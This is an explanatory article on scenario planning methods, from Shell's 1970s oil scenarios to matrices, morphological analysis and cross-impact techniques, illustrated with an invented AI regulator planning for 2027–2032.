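# Scenario planning and narrative forecasts for advanced AI

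## What a scenario is and where the method came from

Scenario planning is a method of preparing for an uncertain future by describing several ways events could go instead of making a single prediction. American nuclear strategists and French planners worked out early forms of it in the 1950s, and the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell made it famous in business after the 1973 oil crisis. Governments, research institutes and independent writers now use it to think about advanced AI, meaning systems that could do much of the intellectual work people do today.

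A scenario differs from a point forecast, which is a single stated outcome, date or probability for a defined question. Suppose a minister asks whether AI systems will be running AI research at the leading companies at the end of 2030, with almost no human researchers involved. If one adviser puts the probability at 40 percent, that is a point forecast.

Another adviser hands over three short accounts of the future without saying which will come true. In the first, AI systems take over AI research in 2028 and speed it up so much that governments start to license it. In the second, AI writes the code and runs the experiments, but a shortage of chips and electricity slows progress, and people still choose the research directions. In the third, a serious accident leads the United States and China to limit the training of new models, and the law keeps humans in charge. Each account is a scenario,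 a description of one way the future could unfold and the causes that lead there. Together they form a scenario set. The minister should read the whole set and ask what the ministry would do in each case.

A narrative forecast is a single detailed, dated story offered as a best guess at how events will go. For example, it might describe a Californian company that hands its research programme to 50,000 copies of its newest model in February 2028. The company's main rival does the same in October, and by the spring of 2030 the remaining human researchers only read summaries. The best-known narrative forecast is AI 2027, published in 2025.

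These answers fail in different ways. Readers can check the point forecast once its date arrives, though they can score a probability of 40 percent only alongside many similar forecasts. The scenario set fails if the real 2030 resembles none of the three accounts, or if reading them changes nobody's plans. The story is harder to judge, because readers can't tell from the prose alone how confident its writers are in each date.

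A few more terms are common in writing about the future of AI. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A model has open weights when its developer publishes the numbers that training produced, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that does most intellectual work about as well as people do, though definitions vary. Superintelligence means AI much better than the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. AI-automated research is AI research that AI systems carry out themselves, so that better AI could speed up the development of still better AI. A coding time horizon measures an AI's ability by the length of the software tasks it can complete, usually with a 50% success rate. An AI with an eight-hour horizon succeeds at that rate on tasks that take a skilled person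 eight hours.

### Three questions about the future

The word "scenario" has no settled meaning. Bradfield, Wright and colleagues (2005), in *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning*, found many definitions in the literature, some of them contradictory. The most common approach is to classify scenarios by what the user wants to know. Börjeson, Höjer, Dreborg and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, distinguish three questions: what will happen, what can happen, and how someone can reach a particular target.

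Predictive scenarios describe what is likely to happen, exploratory scenarios what could happen, and normative scenarios what ought to happen. The guide *scenario methods* lists two types of each. Predictive scenarios are either plain forecasts or "what if" studies, which work out the likely result if a specified event occurs. Exploratory scenarios are either external, about forces the user does not control, or strategic, about what might follow from the user's own choices. Normative scenarios are preserving if the present system can reach the target with adjustments, and transforming if the system itself has to change.

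Not everyone uses the word this broadly. Börjeson and colleagues concede that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, who did much to popularise scenarios in the 1960s, would not have applied the term to predictive studies. Shell's usage is narrower still. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) describes scenarios as "not projections, predictions, or preferences", which leaves only the exploratory kind. In practice, hybrids are common, as van Notten (2003) observed. A narrative forecast is a hybrid that has the form of an exploratory scenario, with actors, causes and turning points, but makes a predictive claim.

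### Kahn, Berger and the planners at Shell

Kahn was a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the American military. He studied nuclear war, and because there was no record to extrapolate from, he worked through imagined sequences of events. He became notorious for arguing in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) that such a war was possible and survivable. In 1961 he left RAND and founded the Hudson Institute, which sold the approach to companies. According to Fosbrook's *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (2017), companies were receptive because by the end of the 1960s many corporate planners had lost faith in forecasts that projected recent economic data forward and ignored social and political change. Energy companies, for example, had invested heavily in chemicals and nuclear power based on growth forecasts and ended up with too much capacity.

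In France, the philosopher and senior official Gaston Berger had meanwhile developed *la prospective*, a study of the long-term future meant to guide present action. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013) write in *Living in the Futures* that the two schools diverged early, as the Americans came to attach probabilities to outcomes and the French concentrated on what should happen. Ted Newland and Pierre Wack, who shaped the method at Shell, knew both schools but didn't follow either. They asked only that a scenario be plausible, meaning that it could happen, whatever its likelihood. Later writers call Shell's approach "intuitive logics" because a group builds the scenarios by reasoning together rather than by formal calculation.

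Newland began in 1965 at the London headquarters, with almost no instructions. In the same year Shell introduced its Unified Planning Machinery, a computer-driven system that planned six years ahead. Oil projects lasted longer than that, and the system's forecasts assumed the world would stay much the same. In 1967 Newland took part in a Hudson Institute exercise with Wack, who then worked for Shell's French company. The exercise contrasted two versions of the year 2000. One was a harmonious world of free trade. In the other, the "world of internal contradictions", oil producers restricted supply, Western governments took control of energy markets, and the big oil companies declined and disappeared.

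### What Shell's scenarios stated about oil

Wack moved to London in 1971, and the main source for what followed is his own account in *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985). The planners first wrote four scenarios. Scenario I continued the old forecast of steady growth. In Scenario II, the governments of oil-producing countries tripled their tax income from oil in 1975, when an agreement they had signed with the companies in Teheran came up for renegotiation. In Scenario III, the rate of economic growth halved, and in Scenario IV, coal and nuclear energy gained a larger share at the expense of oil. The scenarios covered a wide range and each was internally consistent, but Shell's managers could not use them. Wack concluded that the planners had presented uncertainties without giving managers any basis for judging them.

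So the team asked what each producing country would want. Iran's reserves would start to shrink within a few years if it pumped as much oil as the forecasts required, so it would gain more from higher prices than from higher output. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, and inflation eroded savings but not the value of oil left in the ground. Wack found that no exporter had both ample reserves and ample capacity to absorb the revenue, so none had a motive to produce what Western consumers were counting on. Meanwhile, demand was rising fast and the spare capacity that had covered earlier shortages was disappearing. Wack came to treat a disruption as a predetermined element, a development already under way whose consequences were still to come.

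In September 1972 the planners presented six scenarios in two families. The A scenarios all assumed a supply disruption in 1975 but differed in the response: private enterprise coped, governments intervened, or nobody solved the problem and an energy crisis followed. The B scenarios assumed that enough oil would somehow be available, and the planners wrote them mainly to show managers what they would have to believe to carry on as before. B1 required ten years of low growth. In B2, everyone muddled through. B3, the "three-miracles" scenario, required 24 million barrels a day from Saudi Arabia, 13 million from Africa and 6 million from Alaska and Canada. It also required producers to run down their reserves to suit their customers, and no war or accident that would call for spare capacity.

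Top management was impressed enough to extend scenario planning to the central offices and larger operating companies, and to warn the governments of the main consuming countries. The scenarios had only a weak effect lower in the company. Wack estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on them.

For 1973 the team therefore made the disruption part of its main view. It kept two "phantom" scenarios in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late, so managers could measure how much they would regret preparing too early. Planners told the exploration side that it was about to lose most of its concessions, and told refiners and marketers that theirs was becoming a low-growth industry.

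On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces. Ten days later Arab oil ministers met in Kuwait, raised the price of oil, cut production and declared an embargo on countries they regarded as enemies. In Bösch and Graf (2014), *The Energy Crises of the 1970s*, Nuno Luis Madureira puts the cut at 5 million barrels a day and considers it far more effective than the embargo, which shippers evaded by rerouting cargoes. Prices roughly quadrupled. Wack wrote that any Shell managers who had still doubted the scenarios now believed them.

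### How well the success story holds up

Shell's planners had the direction right and the date two years late. On the size of the shock the record is weaker. Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, who joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974, went back to the original scenario books for their prices. Set beside projections from outside Shell, they look like this:

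| Projection | Price per barrel | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Shell study, January 1971 | at most $2.75 by 1975 and $3.50 by 1985 | Jefferson |
| Western governments and public corporations, early 1970s | $3 to $4.50 by 1985, in 1971 prices | Madureira |
| Shell's highest scenario, January 1973 | $6.15 | Jefferson |
| "CRISIS" scenario of the British government's policy staff, May 1973 | $9 | Turnbull |

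The last row comes from *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'* (Turnbull, 2022), a study of Shell and the government of the British prime minister Edward Heath. It is evidence against Madureira's judgment that no one came close to guessing a fourfold rise. The policy staff started from $2.20, so its worst case was a fourfold rise, and its head, Victor Rothschild, told ministers before the embargo that prices might quadruple. Jefferson also recalls privately giving Shell's chairman a guess of $10 to $12, but he wrote this down half a century later and had an interest in defending his forecast.

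Others outside Shell also saw trouble coming. James Akins, who directed fuels and energy at the US State Department, published much the same conclusion in April 1973. He drew on his knowledge of Arab governments and recent history and did not use a scenario set. BP gave Heath a warning like Shell's. Most official forecasters remained calm, and Britain's Department of Trade and Industry still expected prices to fall. People who combined the economics of oil with the politics of the producers could foresee the shock, whether or not they wrote scenarios.

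How much credit the planners deserve also depends on what caused the shock, and Madureira sets out three rival explanations. Some economists hold that demand had exceeded supply and a large price rise was due in any case, which is close to what Wack's team had argued. Another school stresses the producers' new control over their reserves and their interest in conserving them, which the team had also seen. The third explanation is that the war plans of Egypt and Saudi Arabia were decisive. If so, Shell was right about the outcome partly for the wrong reasons, because its planners gave political events a small role and did not know about those plans.

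The Shell case is also an odd model for a method that is not supposed to predict. By May 1973, when Shell's planners circulated a paper on the effects of the oil market on the world economy, they were concentrating on a single scenario of sharply higher prices. People later admired a forecast that the planners had reached by using scenarios. Hindsight may also have shaped some of the story. In his article, Wack calls the 1973 scenarios "the Rapids" and compares Shell to a canoeist who hears white water around the bend, but Jefferson dates that name to a report of October 1974, a year after the embargo.

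There is little evidence for the popular claim that the scenarios caused Shell's later rise among the oil companies. Fosbrook has questioned whether they affected operating strategy at all and attributes the method's fame largely to business schools. Turnbull accepts much of this but finds evidence in Wack's papers that the forecasts did influence the company. The early scenarios encouraged Shell to buy half of a nuclear reactor business, Gulf General Atomics, in 1973, but it gave up the stake in 1981 after concluding that the reactor could not be built at a profit. Jefferson says that Wack and Newland were slow to take seriously the instability in the Middle East later in the 1970s and the price collapse that eventually followed. Wilkinson and Kupers, a former Shell scenario planner and a former Shell executive, report that top management largely ignored the scenarios in the 1980s and came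 close to closing the operation at least three times. Showing that scenarios made Shell richer would require comparing it with a company that had the same warnings but no scenarios, and BP would be an obvious first candidate.

Historians have also revised the account of whom the scenarios were for. Wack describes the briefings to governments as informal advice. Turnbull, using Wack's papers and the British National Archives, argues that Shell was trying to steer policy. Its executives feared that a supply crisis would lead consuming countries to regulate or nationalise the industry. They wanted governments to save energy and develop other fuels, which would weaken the bargaining position of OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, without bringing the companies under state control. Shell's chairman, David Barran, took the warning to Heath in the autumn of 1971. Rothschild had been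 Shell's research director before he headed the policy staff, and an employee on loan from Shell wrote the staff's study of energy conservation.

The archives provide better evidence of access and intent than of results. Heath shelved Rothschild's first briefing because he thought it would confuse ministers, and other departments were still resisting the conservation study when the embargo began. Turnbull sees the lasting effect in the idea that market prices would save energy better than state planning, which later became one argument for privatising Britain's energy industries.

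In *Ghost in a Shell*, Andersson (2021) finds that the same interest shaped the design of the scenarios. Andersson argues that from the 1967 exercise to the 1990s, Shell's planners kept returning to one contrast, between a prosperous world of open markets led by multinational companies and a world of decline under state control. This oversimplifies the 1972 set, whose six scenarios depended mostly on oil supply. But when a set was built around the contrast, executives and ministers who debated which world they preferred had already accepted Shell's choice of alternatives.

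## Driving forces and critical uncertainties

In intuitive logics, a team lists the factors that could shape the question under study, decides which ones it can treat as settled, and builds contrasting scenarios from those that remain open.

A driving force is a trend or actor that shapes the question being studied. *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems* (Wright, Cairns and colleagues, 2019) includes political, economic, social, technological, ecological and legal factors. For AI, driving forces include the price of computing power, the rivalry between the United States and China, and the public's reaction to accidents.

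Some driving forces are predetermined elements, which are already under way, as was the oil disruption that Shell's planners foresaw. Wack's example was heavy monsoon rain over the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows the rain has fallen can expect trouble at Rishikesh within two days, at Allahabad three or four days later, and at Benares two days after that. A close equivalent in AI is a model whose weights are already public. People have copied the files to many computers and no later law can recover every copy, so the model will still be able to do in 2032 whatever it can do in 2027.

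A long-running trend is not a predetermined element. Spending on data centres may have risen for years, but investors can stop. A law due to take effect next year may also seem certain, but the legislature can postpone it. Wack thought that errors in studies of the future came more often from poor observation than from poor reasoning. Burt and Wright (2006), in *Pre-determined elements in the business environment*, complain that planners have given the idea of predetermined elements little attention.

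A critical uncertainty is a driving force that is both important and uncertain. Nobody knows which company will have the best model in 2030, but a regulator's job would be much the same whichever it was, so this is not a critical uncertainty for the regulator. How far the best open-weight model trails the leading labs is one, because far fewer people could run a dangerous system if the gap were three years instead of three months, and that would change the regulator's job.

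### A regulator plans for 2027 to 2032

Published versions of the method have from five to fifteen or more steps. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) summarises the usual one, an eight-stage procedure by George Wright and George Cairns. In an invented example of the procedure, the AI regulator of a mid-sized country with no leading lab of its own wants to plan for 2027 to 2032.

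The team begins with a focal question and a time frame, in this case what staff, testing facilities and legal powers the regulator will need by 2032. In the basic method, the scenarios describe the world the planning organisation will have to work in, not the organisation itself. Here, that world includes decisions made in Washington and Beijing.

Participants then write down driving forces, first alone and then as a group, and cluster them by drawing arrows from causes to effects. One cluster might contain the cost of training, the willingness of Chinese companies to publish weights, and the ease of copying a rival's model by training on its answers. These all lead to one outcome, the gap between the best open-weight model and the best model of any kind. The group doesn't yet decide whether the gap will grow or shrink. In the next stage, it names two outcomes for each cluster that are as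 extreme as is plausible, in this case a lag of less than six months and one of more than two years.

The group now rates the forces by their impact on the focal question and by how uncertain they are. The regulator's ratings might look like this:

| Driving force | Impact | Uncertainty | Use in the scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between open-weight and leading models | High | High | First axis |
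| Government approval of large training runs | High | High | Second axis |
| Speed of AI-automated research | High | High | Held in reserve |
| Continued use of weights already published | High | Low | Predetermined, so present in every scenario |
| Which company has the best model | Low | High | Background detail |

The top two uncertainties become the axes of a two-by-two matrix. The first axis is how far behind open-weight models are. The second is whether a training run above a set amount of computing needs approval from the American and Chinese governments before it starts. The group notes a few features of each of the four combinations, and smaller teams turn the notes into storylines that explain what happens, in what order, who does it and why.

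Many planners add early signs to watch for. Wright and colleagues cite work on Nokia and the oil company Statoil, which both connected their scenarios to continuous monitoring of the business environment. A useful sign is much more likely in one future than in the others. A new record on an AI test would be a poor choice because it would fit all four of the regulator's futures.

The first future, "Everybody's Model", combines a small gap with no approval rule. Companies keep publishing strong models to win customers for their other services, and legislators see no point in licensing what anyone can download. By 2030 a hospital, a bank and a fraud ring can all run much the same system on rented machines. The regulator polices how people use models because it can't reach the developers. An early sign would be an approval bill that fails because its opponents point to free foreign models.

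In "The Side Door" the gap is just as small, but a serious accident in 2028 leads both governments to require approval. Inspectors watch the largest training runs, while smaller developers reproduce the results within months using cheaper methods that stay below the threshold, so the regulator knows a great deal about the leading models but very little about the copies. It should look out for labs that request exemptions by arguing that an open-weight model can already do what their planned model would do.

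"House Rules" is the scenario with a large gap and no approval. Training has become so expensive that companies no longer give their models away, and three or four of them decide for themselves what to test and disclose. The regulator depends on their goodwill. The sign of this scenario is that the main publishers of open weights hold back their best model twice in a row and no government asks to examine it.

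The last scenario, "The Licence Office", combines a large gap with compulsory approval. The two governments license a handful of labs on condition that they keep their weights secret, and open-weight developers can't get enough chips to keep up. The regulator has few products to supervise, but it needs foreign officials to share their test results. An early sign of this scenario would be a government demanding that a lab promise secrecy before training begins.

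### Two axes and what they leave out

Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007), in *The current state of scenario development*, counted more than two dozen ways to build scenarios and found that the matrix had become the default. They praise it as easy enough for busy professionals but consider it almost impossible to capture the future's uncertainties in two dimensions. The regulator's table shows the problem, because AI-automated research scored high on both counts and was still left out of the matrix. If it took off in 2029, all four storylines would need rewriting.

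Adding axes soon produces too many scenarios to manage. A third axis doubles the number of combinations to eight, and five uncertainties with three outcomes each produce 243. Defenders of the matrix can reply that it is meant to organise a discussion, and that an uncertainty left off the axes can appear as an event in one or two storylines. That is reasonable as long as the scenario writers do include it.

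The two ends of an axis may also leave out possibilities that don't involve a third force. Roth, Kiškienė and colleagues (2024), in *N-Factorial Scenarios*, analyze a published matrix on digital technology in which one axis runs from laissez-faire to a state that actively builds new systems, leaving no place for socialist central planning. They propose turning each end of each axis into a separate yes-or-no question, giving four questions and sixteen combinations. The regulator's second axis has the same gap, since governments could skip approval and make developers pay for any damage, or ban the largest training runs. Sixteen scenarios are too many to write, but listing the combinations is a quick way to find a missing one.

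Another weakness is that the axes often influence each other. Approval might narrow the gap by delaying the leading labs while others catch up, or widen it if governments forbid licensed labs to publish weights. Roth and colleagues quote a rule from Wright and Cairns that if any of the four combinations looks implausible, the axes are not independent, and the team should merge them and make a third factor the second axis. The regulator's axes would pass, because all four futures could happen. But the rule detects only dependence strong enough to rule out a combination. Weaker links still make some futures more likely than others, which readers can easily miss when they see four equal boxes.

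Carelessly chosen end points can tie together two things that can vary separately. UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, advises planners to check how drivers influence one another, but the sample axis in its guide runs from "Rapid, equitable adoption" of AI to "Slow, uneven adoption". This axis combines speed with equity, so the matrix leaves out rapid adoption that benefits only the rich.

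Scenarios built from the extreme ends of each axis also leave out mixed outcomes. Open-weight models could trail by a month in programming and by three years in biology, or the United States could require approval while China does not. Planners usually treat the axes as sliding scales, so in principle the matrix includes such cases, but in practice teams write up the corners. Teams do have a reason to avoid the middle. Bishop and colleagues report that planners gave up the old sets of best, worst and middle cases because clients almost always chose the middle one.

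The extremes that people pick may even be too moderate. Derbyshire and colleagues asked participants in an experiment to estimate high and low outcomes for either the coronavirus pandemic or the British housing market. People asked for "surprising" values gave more extreme estimates than those asked for "plausible" ones, while "plausible" and "probable" produced much the same answers. This is a good argument for asking for "surprising" values when a team sets the ends of its axes. It doesn't help with mixtures, for which the regulator would do better to write a fifth scenario where only one of the two governments requires approval.

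Planners don't agree on what the 2×2 matrix is for. Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014), in *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method*, contrast two interpretations within the intuitive logics school, which their subtitle labels "grid or frames". They argue that the method looks simple but involves a choice planners should make openly. Van 't Klooster and van Asselt (2006), in *Practicing the Scenario-Axes Technique*, spent two years observing futurists at a Dutch planning institute, who variously used the axes as a backbone, a building scaffold or a foundation. In theory the axes align different views of the future, but at the institute all three uses coexisted.

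### Who is in the room

Participants' professions and seniority both affect which uncertainties a group selects. Lawyers would probably rank the approval rule first, and security officers might put the theft of model weights on an axis. Wright and colleagues point out that nothing in the basic method stops junior staff from keeping quiet when their view would displease a senior manager.

They recommend bringing in outsiders with unconventional but well-informed views, and having each subgroup attack another's finished scenario. Organised disagreement has some experimental support. In a 1989 study by Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, groups that used a devil's advocate or a structured debate rated their decisions higher than groups that sought consensus, and thought they had questioned assumptions better. These were the participants' own ratings, so they don't show that the decisions were better.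 Wright and Cairns (2020), in *Does the facilitator of a scenario development activity need substantive knowledge*, consider a facilitator's active involvement with the participants more important than expertise in the topic.

Relying on outsiders has its own risk, because leaders can ignore them. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarises a case from NASA's Johnson Space Center. In 2005 its new director asked for a twenty-year strategy, and a hand-picked team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios. In one, the centre connected NASA with commercial and foreign partners. At a retreat in 2006 the leaders rejected all three, many because they thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, and wrote alternatives closer to their existing plans. The idea of a connecting role survived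 and later led to alliances with industry. Leaders who had helped to write the scenarios might have accepted them sooner, but they might also have left out commercial spaceflight.

### Better reasoning about causes

A team can choose independent axes, invite the right people and still learn little. This happened to Wack in an early trial at Shell's French company. The four scenarios combined large or small supplies of natural gas with liberalised or unchanged national oil rules, and they led only to obvious and conflicting strategies. The regulator could likewise learn only to hire inspectors if approval comes and not to hire them if it doesn't. The remedy was to study motives more closely, as Wack's team later did with the oil producers. For the regulator, that would mean asking what companies gain by publishing weights and when they would stop.

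Several later proposals try to make this kind of analysis more systematic. Derbyshire and Wright (2017), in *Augmenting the Intuitive Logics scenario planning method*, argue that planners look too much for what Aristotle called efficient causes, events that bring about later events. An accident that prompts an approval law is one. They want teams to look for his other types of cause too:

- A material cause lies in what a thing is made of, and planners look here for sudden changes of state, as when water freezes. A training method that needed very few chips would have this effect, because a threshold based on computing would no longer catch anything.
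- A formal cause is a structure that helps or hinders action, such as a law or a strategic plan.
- A final cause is the motive of someone with the power to act. Leading labs might support approval because it burdens their smaller rivals.

One type of cause can block another. A terrible accident may not lead to an approval law if the legislature's rules let a minority block the law, or if powerful companies oppose it. A diagram that contains only events would omit both obstacles.

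MacKay and Stoyanova (2016), in *Scenario planning with a sociological eye*, add an analysis of how people's dispositions and social structures shape each other, including the unintended results of people's actions. They applied it to an exercise before the Scottish independence referendum. Bradfield, Derbyshire and Wright (2016), in *The critical role of history in scenario thinking*, would make historical analysis central. The regulator could ask how approval rules began in other industries. In the United States, an untested medicine killed about a hundred people in 1937, and the next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. This precedent makes a quick change in the law after an accident more plausible, though an AI developer can publish a file more easily than a pharmaceutical company could move its product abroad.

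### The faster Oxford procedure

A conventional scenario exercise can last six months or more. *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, published by Ramirez, Lang and colleagues in December 2025, describes a shorter procedure from Oxford. It starts with the "ghost scenario", the future that an organisation implicitly assumes in its current strategy. Planners identify it through interviews or old strategy documents, choose a few of its assumptions with senior managers, and write scenarios in which those assumptions fail. They use language models to help with the research and drafting.

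The Finnish food company Fazer listed 15 assumptions, and 20 senior employees worked on eight of them in a two-day workshop. Within two months of starting, the team had about six scenarios. One, about failing harvests, made managers consider how climate change would affect their suppliers. They had previously treated it mainly as a matter of cutting emissions. Unum, a British insurer, began in January 2025, held a one-day workshop in February and presented its scenarios to executives in March.

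Two of the four authors work for these companies, and neither exercise was run alongside a conventional one for comparison. The article is therefore good evidence that the procedure is quick and that managers liked it, but not that it leads to better strategies. The procedure would suit the regulator if the regulator's ghost scenario were a world in which a few cooperative companies make every dangerous model. Participants would then discuss the gap between open-weight and leading models from the first day. However, they could still miss a force that appears in nobody's assumptions.

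The shorter route can still produce a matrix. Unum settled on two critical uncertainties: whether AI would mainly destroy jobs or create skilled ones, and how far the government would intervene in the labour market. Its four final scenarios were the ghost scenario and three alternatives.

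## Internal consistency and the formal methods that test it

When a team uses more than two axes, some of the many combinations make no sense, and discarding those shortens the list. A scenario is internally consistent if all its parts can be true at once. For example, a world where no government restricts AI training but labs wait months for a training licence is inconsistent.

An internally consistent scenario can still be unlikely. Suppose every country bans large training runs next month, all of them obey, and progress slows sharply. No part of this story contradicts another, but hardly anyone would expect it to happen. A consistent scenario also isn't necessarily useful, as Wack's team at Shell learned from its first four scenarios.

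A careful reader can find the contradictions in a short scenario, but this becomes hard when a scenario combines ten or fifteen factors. Planners have developed formal methods to help.

### Morphological analysis

The astronomer Fritz Zwicky pioneered morphological analysis, and Tom Ritchey of the Swedish Morphological Society later developed a computer-aided version. A team using the method lists the factors that matter and gives each a few possible states. A combination takes one state from every factor, so ten factors with five states each give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations.

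Ten factors with five states each produce 9,765,625 combinations, too many to read, so the team judges pairs of states instead. The ten factors form 45 pairs, and each of these contains 25 pairs of states, which makes 1,125 judgments. At one a minute, they would take about 19 hours, while reading every combination would take more than 18 years without a break. Ruling out one impossible pair of states removes all 390,625 combinations that contain it.

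*Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015) gives three grounds for ruling out a pair of options. Some pairs are contradictions in terms, such as building only in the largest cities and giving everyone in the country the same quality of shelter, two options in a study of Swedish bomb shelters. Other pairs conflict with what people know about the world, such as a plan to reduce earthquake risk by preventing earthquakes. Others are possible but rejected on normative grounds. Swedish fire chiefs, for example, ruled out giving rescue services special equipment for chemical accidents without training because it is bad practice.

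Normative exclusions suit a team designing a policy, but they are dangerous in scenarios of what could happen. For example, a regulator needs to plan for a lab publishing a model it knows to be dangerous, even though that behavior is unacceptable.

*General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2022) reports that checking pairs can remove 90 or even 99 percent of a typical set of combinations. At 99 percent, almost 98,000 of the 9.8 million would remain. It often removes fewer for the distant future, because people can't confidently rule out much that far ahead. This probably applies to AI in the 2030s, so a team would still need some other way to choose which scenarios to write.

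Teams can also rule out too many combinations. For example, they might decide that scarce chips are incompatible with open-weight models that are close behind the leaders, because scarce chips make training expensive. But that conflict depends on the cost of training, so the two could coexist if there were a cheaper training method. Ritchey therefore advises teams to ask whether the connection between each pair of factors is direct.

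The method can also make the opposite error and accept an inconsistent scenario, because it checks states in pairs and some conflicts appear only among three. Suppose one lab starts a giant training run, a rival starts another, and the world has enough chips for only one. Any two of these can be true together, so a check of pairs would accept all three.

Much of the benefit comes before the team rules anything out. Ritchey calls the procedure a "garbage detector" because the first attempt usually shows that some factors are too vague to judge. The team cannot decide whether "strong regulation" is compatible with fast progress, for example, until it has agreed what the regulation would require.

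### Fifteen million futures for AI

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, applied morphological analysis to AI. They used 14 factors, including the speed of the transition to advanced AI, the region that leads and the strength of international governance. Each factor had three or four possible states, which gave 15,116,544 combinations. They then surveyed people who work on AI or its risks and received 79 sets of ratings for how likely each state was and 42 for its impact.

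The researchers averaged the ratings for pairs of states, and a clustering algorithm sorted the pairs into groups with similar scores. From these they wrote four futures:

- In "Balancing Act", countries turn inward, AI remains weak, and advanced systems are more than 40 years away.
- In "Accelerating Change", Western technology giants gain power faster than institutions can adapt.
- "Shadow Intelligent Networks" describes general abilities that emerge from many simple systems communicating with each other.
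- "Emergence" is a sudden leap in ability within 20 years, outside the West and during an arms race. It scored as the least likely of the four and the most consequential.

This procedure hardly tests consistency, because respondents rated each state separately and nobody judged whether two states could coexist. Averaging the scores doesn't show whether they could. For example, a fast takeoff, meaning an abrupt jump in AI's abilities, had a likelihood score of 0.45, and low capability had 0.27. Their average of 0.36 doesn't reflect that the two are nearly incompatible.

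The paper describes a step that removes inconsistent pairs, but its only example is a state paired with itself. After this step 1,120 pairs remained, although the 46 states in the paper's table form only 981 pairs across different factors. Whatever explains the difference, the step can't have removed many pairs. One result is that governance and safety standards improve in "Accelerating Change" despite the rivalry between blocs. This could happen, but the scenario includes it because the scores were similar, and no one had to explain what would cause it.

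A review of scenario methods by the research group Convergence Analysis adds that the four futures are only as good a guide as the expert forecasts behind them. It also describes a study of European competition law by Hua and Belfield, in which five factors gave 486 combinations. Hua and Belfield assessed the factors almost entirely one at a time, which made the work manageable but could not show effects that depend on two factors together.

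### Probabilities that can't all be right

The averages in Kilian's study have another flaw. Artificial general intelligence scored 0.51 for likelihood and a competitive takeoff scored 0.55, so the pair was given their average, 0.53. If these were probabilities, the chance of both could not be higher than 0.51, because two events together can't be more likely than either one. Probabilistic cross-impact analysis uses rules of this kind to check experts' judgments.

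Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed cross-impact analysis at RAND. *The Methodological Basis for Low Carbon Scenarios* (Hughes, 2011) mentions a 1966 study for Kaiser Aluminium as an early application. Experts estimate the probability of each event, and then how probable it would be if another event occurred. The analyst uses these estimates to look for the most likely combinations of events.

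Let A be an American law that requires approval for large training runs by 2030, and let B be a similar Chinese law. An expert gives A a probability of 0.5 and B a probability of 0.3. The expert also thinks China would be more likely to act if the United States did, and puts the probability of B given A at 0.7. By definition,

P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

An expert who assigns a probability of 0.5 to an American law passing (A), 0.3 to a Chinese law passing (B), and 0.7 to B given A has given incoherent answers. The probability that both laws pass can't exceed 0.3, so the probability of B given A can't exceed 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. An answer of 0.7 would imply a probability of 0.35 that both pass, and of minus 0.1 that the Chinese law passes if the American one fails.

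The expert has to change at least one of the three numbers, and the calculation can't show which. Perhaps 0.7 was too high, or perhaps 0.3 was too low because the expert had not considered how much Beijing watches Washington. An answer of 0.5 would be coherent and would imply a 10 percent chance of the Chinese law without the American one. If that seems wrong, the expert has learned something about their own beliefs. Coherent answers can still be badly mistaken, since coherence only means that the expert's numbers are consistent with each other.

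The number of estimates also grows quickly. Ten events require ten initial probabilities and 90 conditional ones, and they can combine in 1,024 ways. Even a complete and coherent set of these estimates doesn't determine the probability of each combination. To rank the combinations, the analyst has to add an assumption, which anyone using the ranking needs to know.

### Cross-impact balances

Cross-impact balances, a method Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published in 2006, needs no probabilities. Experts score how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another, often from −3 to +3. The *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* page of ZIRIUS, the Stuttgart institute where the method originated, recommends this type of approach for systems that people understand only qualitatively but that are too complex to analyse in their heads.

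A small example has three factors. AI progress is fast or slow, government control of AI is tight or loose, and the leading firms are few or many. The scores below are invented. A positive score favours the state at the head of the column, and a negative score favours its opposite.

| If this holds | Effect on "fast" | Effect on "tight" | Effect on "few" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | | +1 | +1 |
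| Slow progress | | −1 | −1 |
| Tight control | −2 | | +2 |
| Loose control | +2 | | −2 |
| Few firms | −1 | +2 | |
| Many firms | +1 | −2 | |

Each number is a claim about cause and effect. Tight control scores −2 for its effect on fast progress because approval takes time, and +2 for its effect on few firms because small companies can't afford to comply. Few firms scores +2 for its effect on tight control because a government can supervise three companies more easily than three hundred.

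To test a combination, the analyst adds up the effects on each factor and checks whether the total favours the state that the combination already contains. Take fast progress, tight control and few firms. The effects on "fast" are −2 from tight control and −1 from few firms, a total of −3. The other two factors push progress towards slow, so the combination fails, even though its control and firms both pass. The full results are:

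| Combination | Total for "fast" | Total for "tight" | Total for "few" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, tight, few | −3 | +3 | +3 | Fails on pace |
| Fast, tight, many | −1 | −1 | +3 | Fails on all three |
| Fast, loose, few | +1 | +3 | −1 | Fails on control and firms |
| Fast, loose, many | +3 | −1 | −1 | Consistent |
| Slow, tight, few | −3 | +1 | +1 | Consistent |
| Slow, tight, many | −1 | −3 | +1 | Fails on control and firms |
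| Slow, loose, few | +1 | +1 | −3 | Fails on all three |
| Slow, loose, many | +3 | −3 | −3 | Fails on pace |

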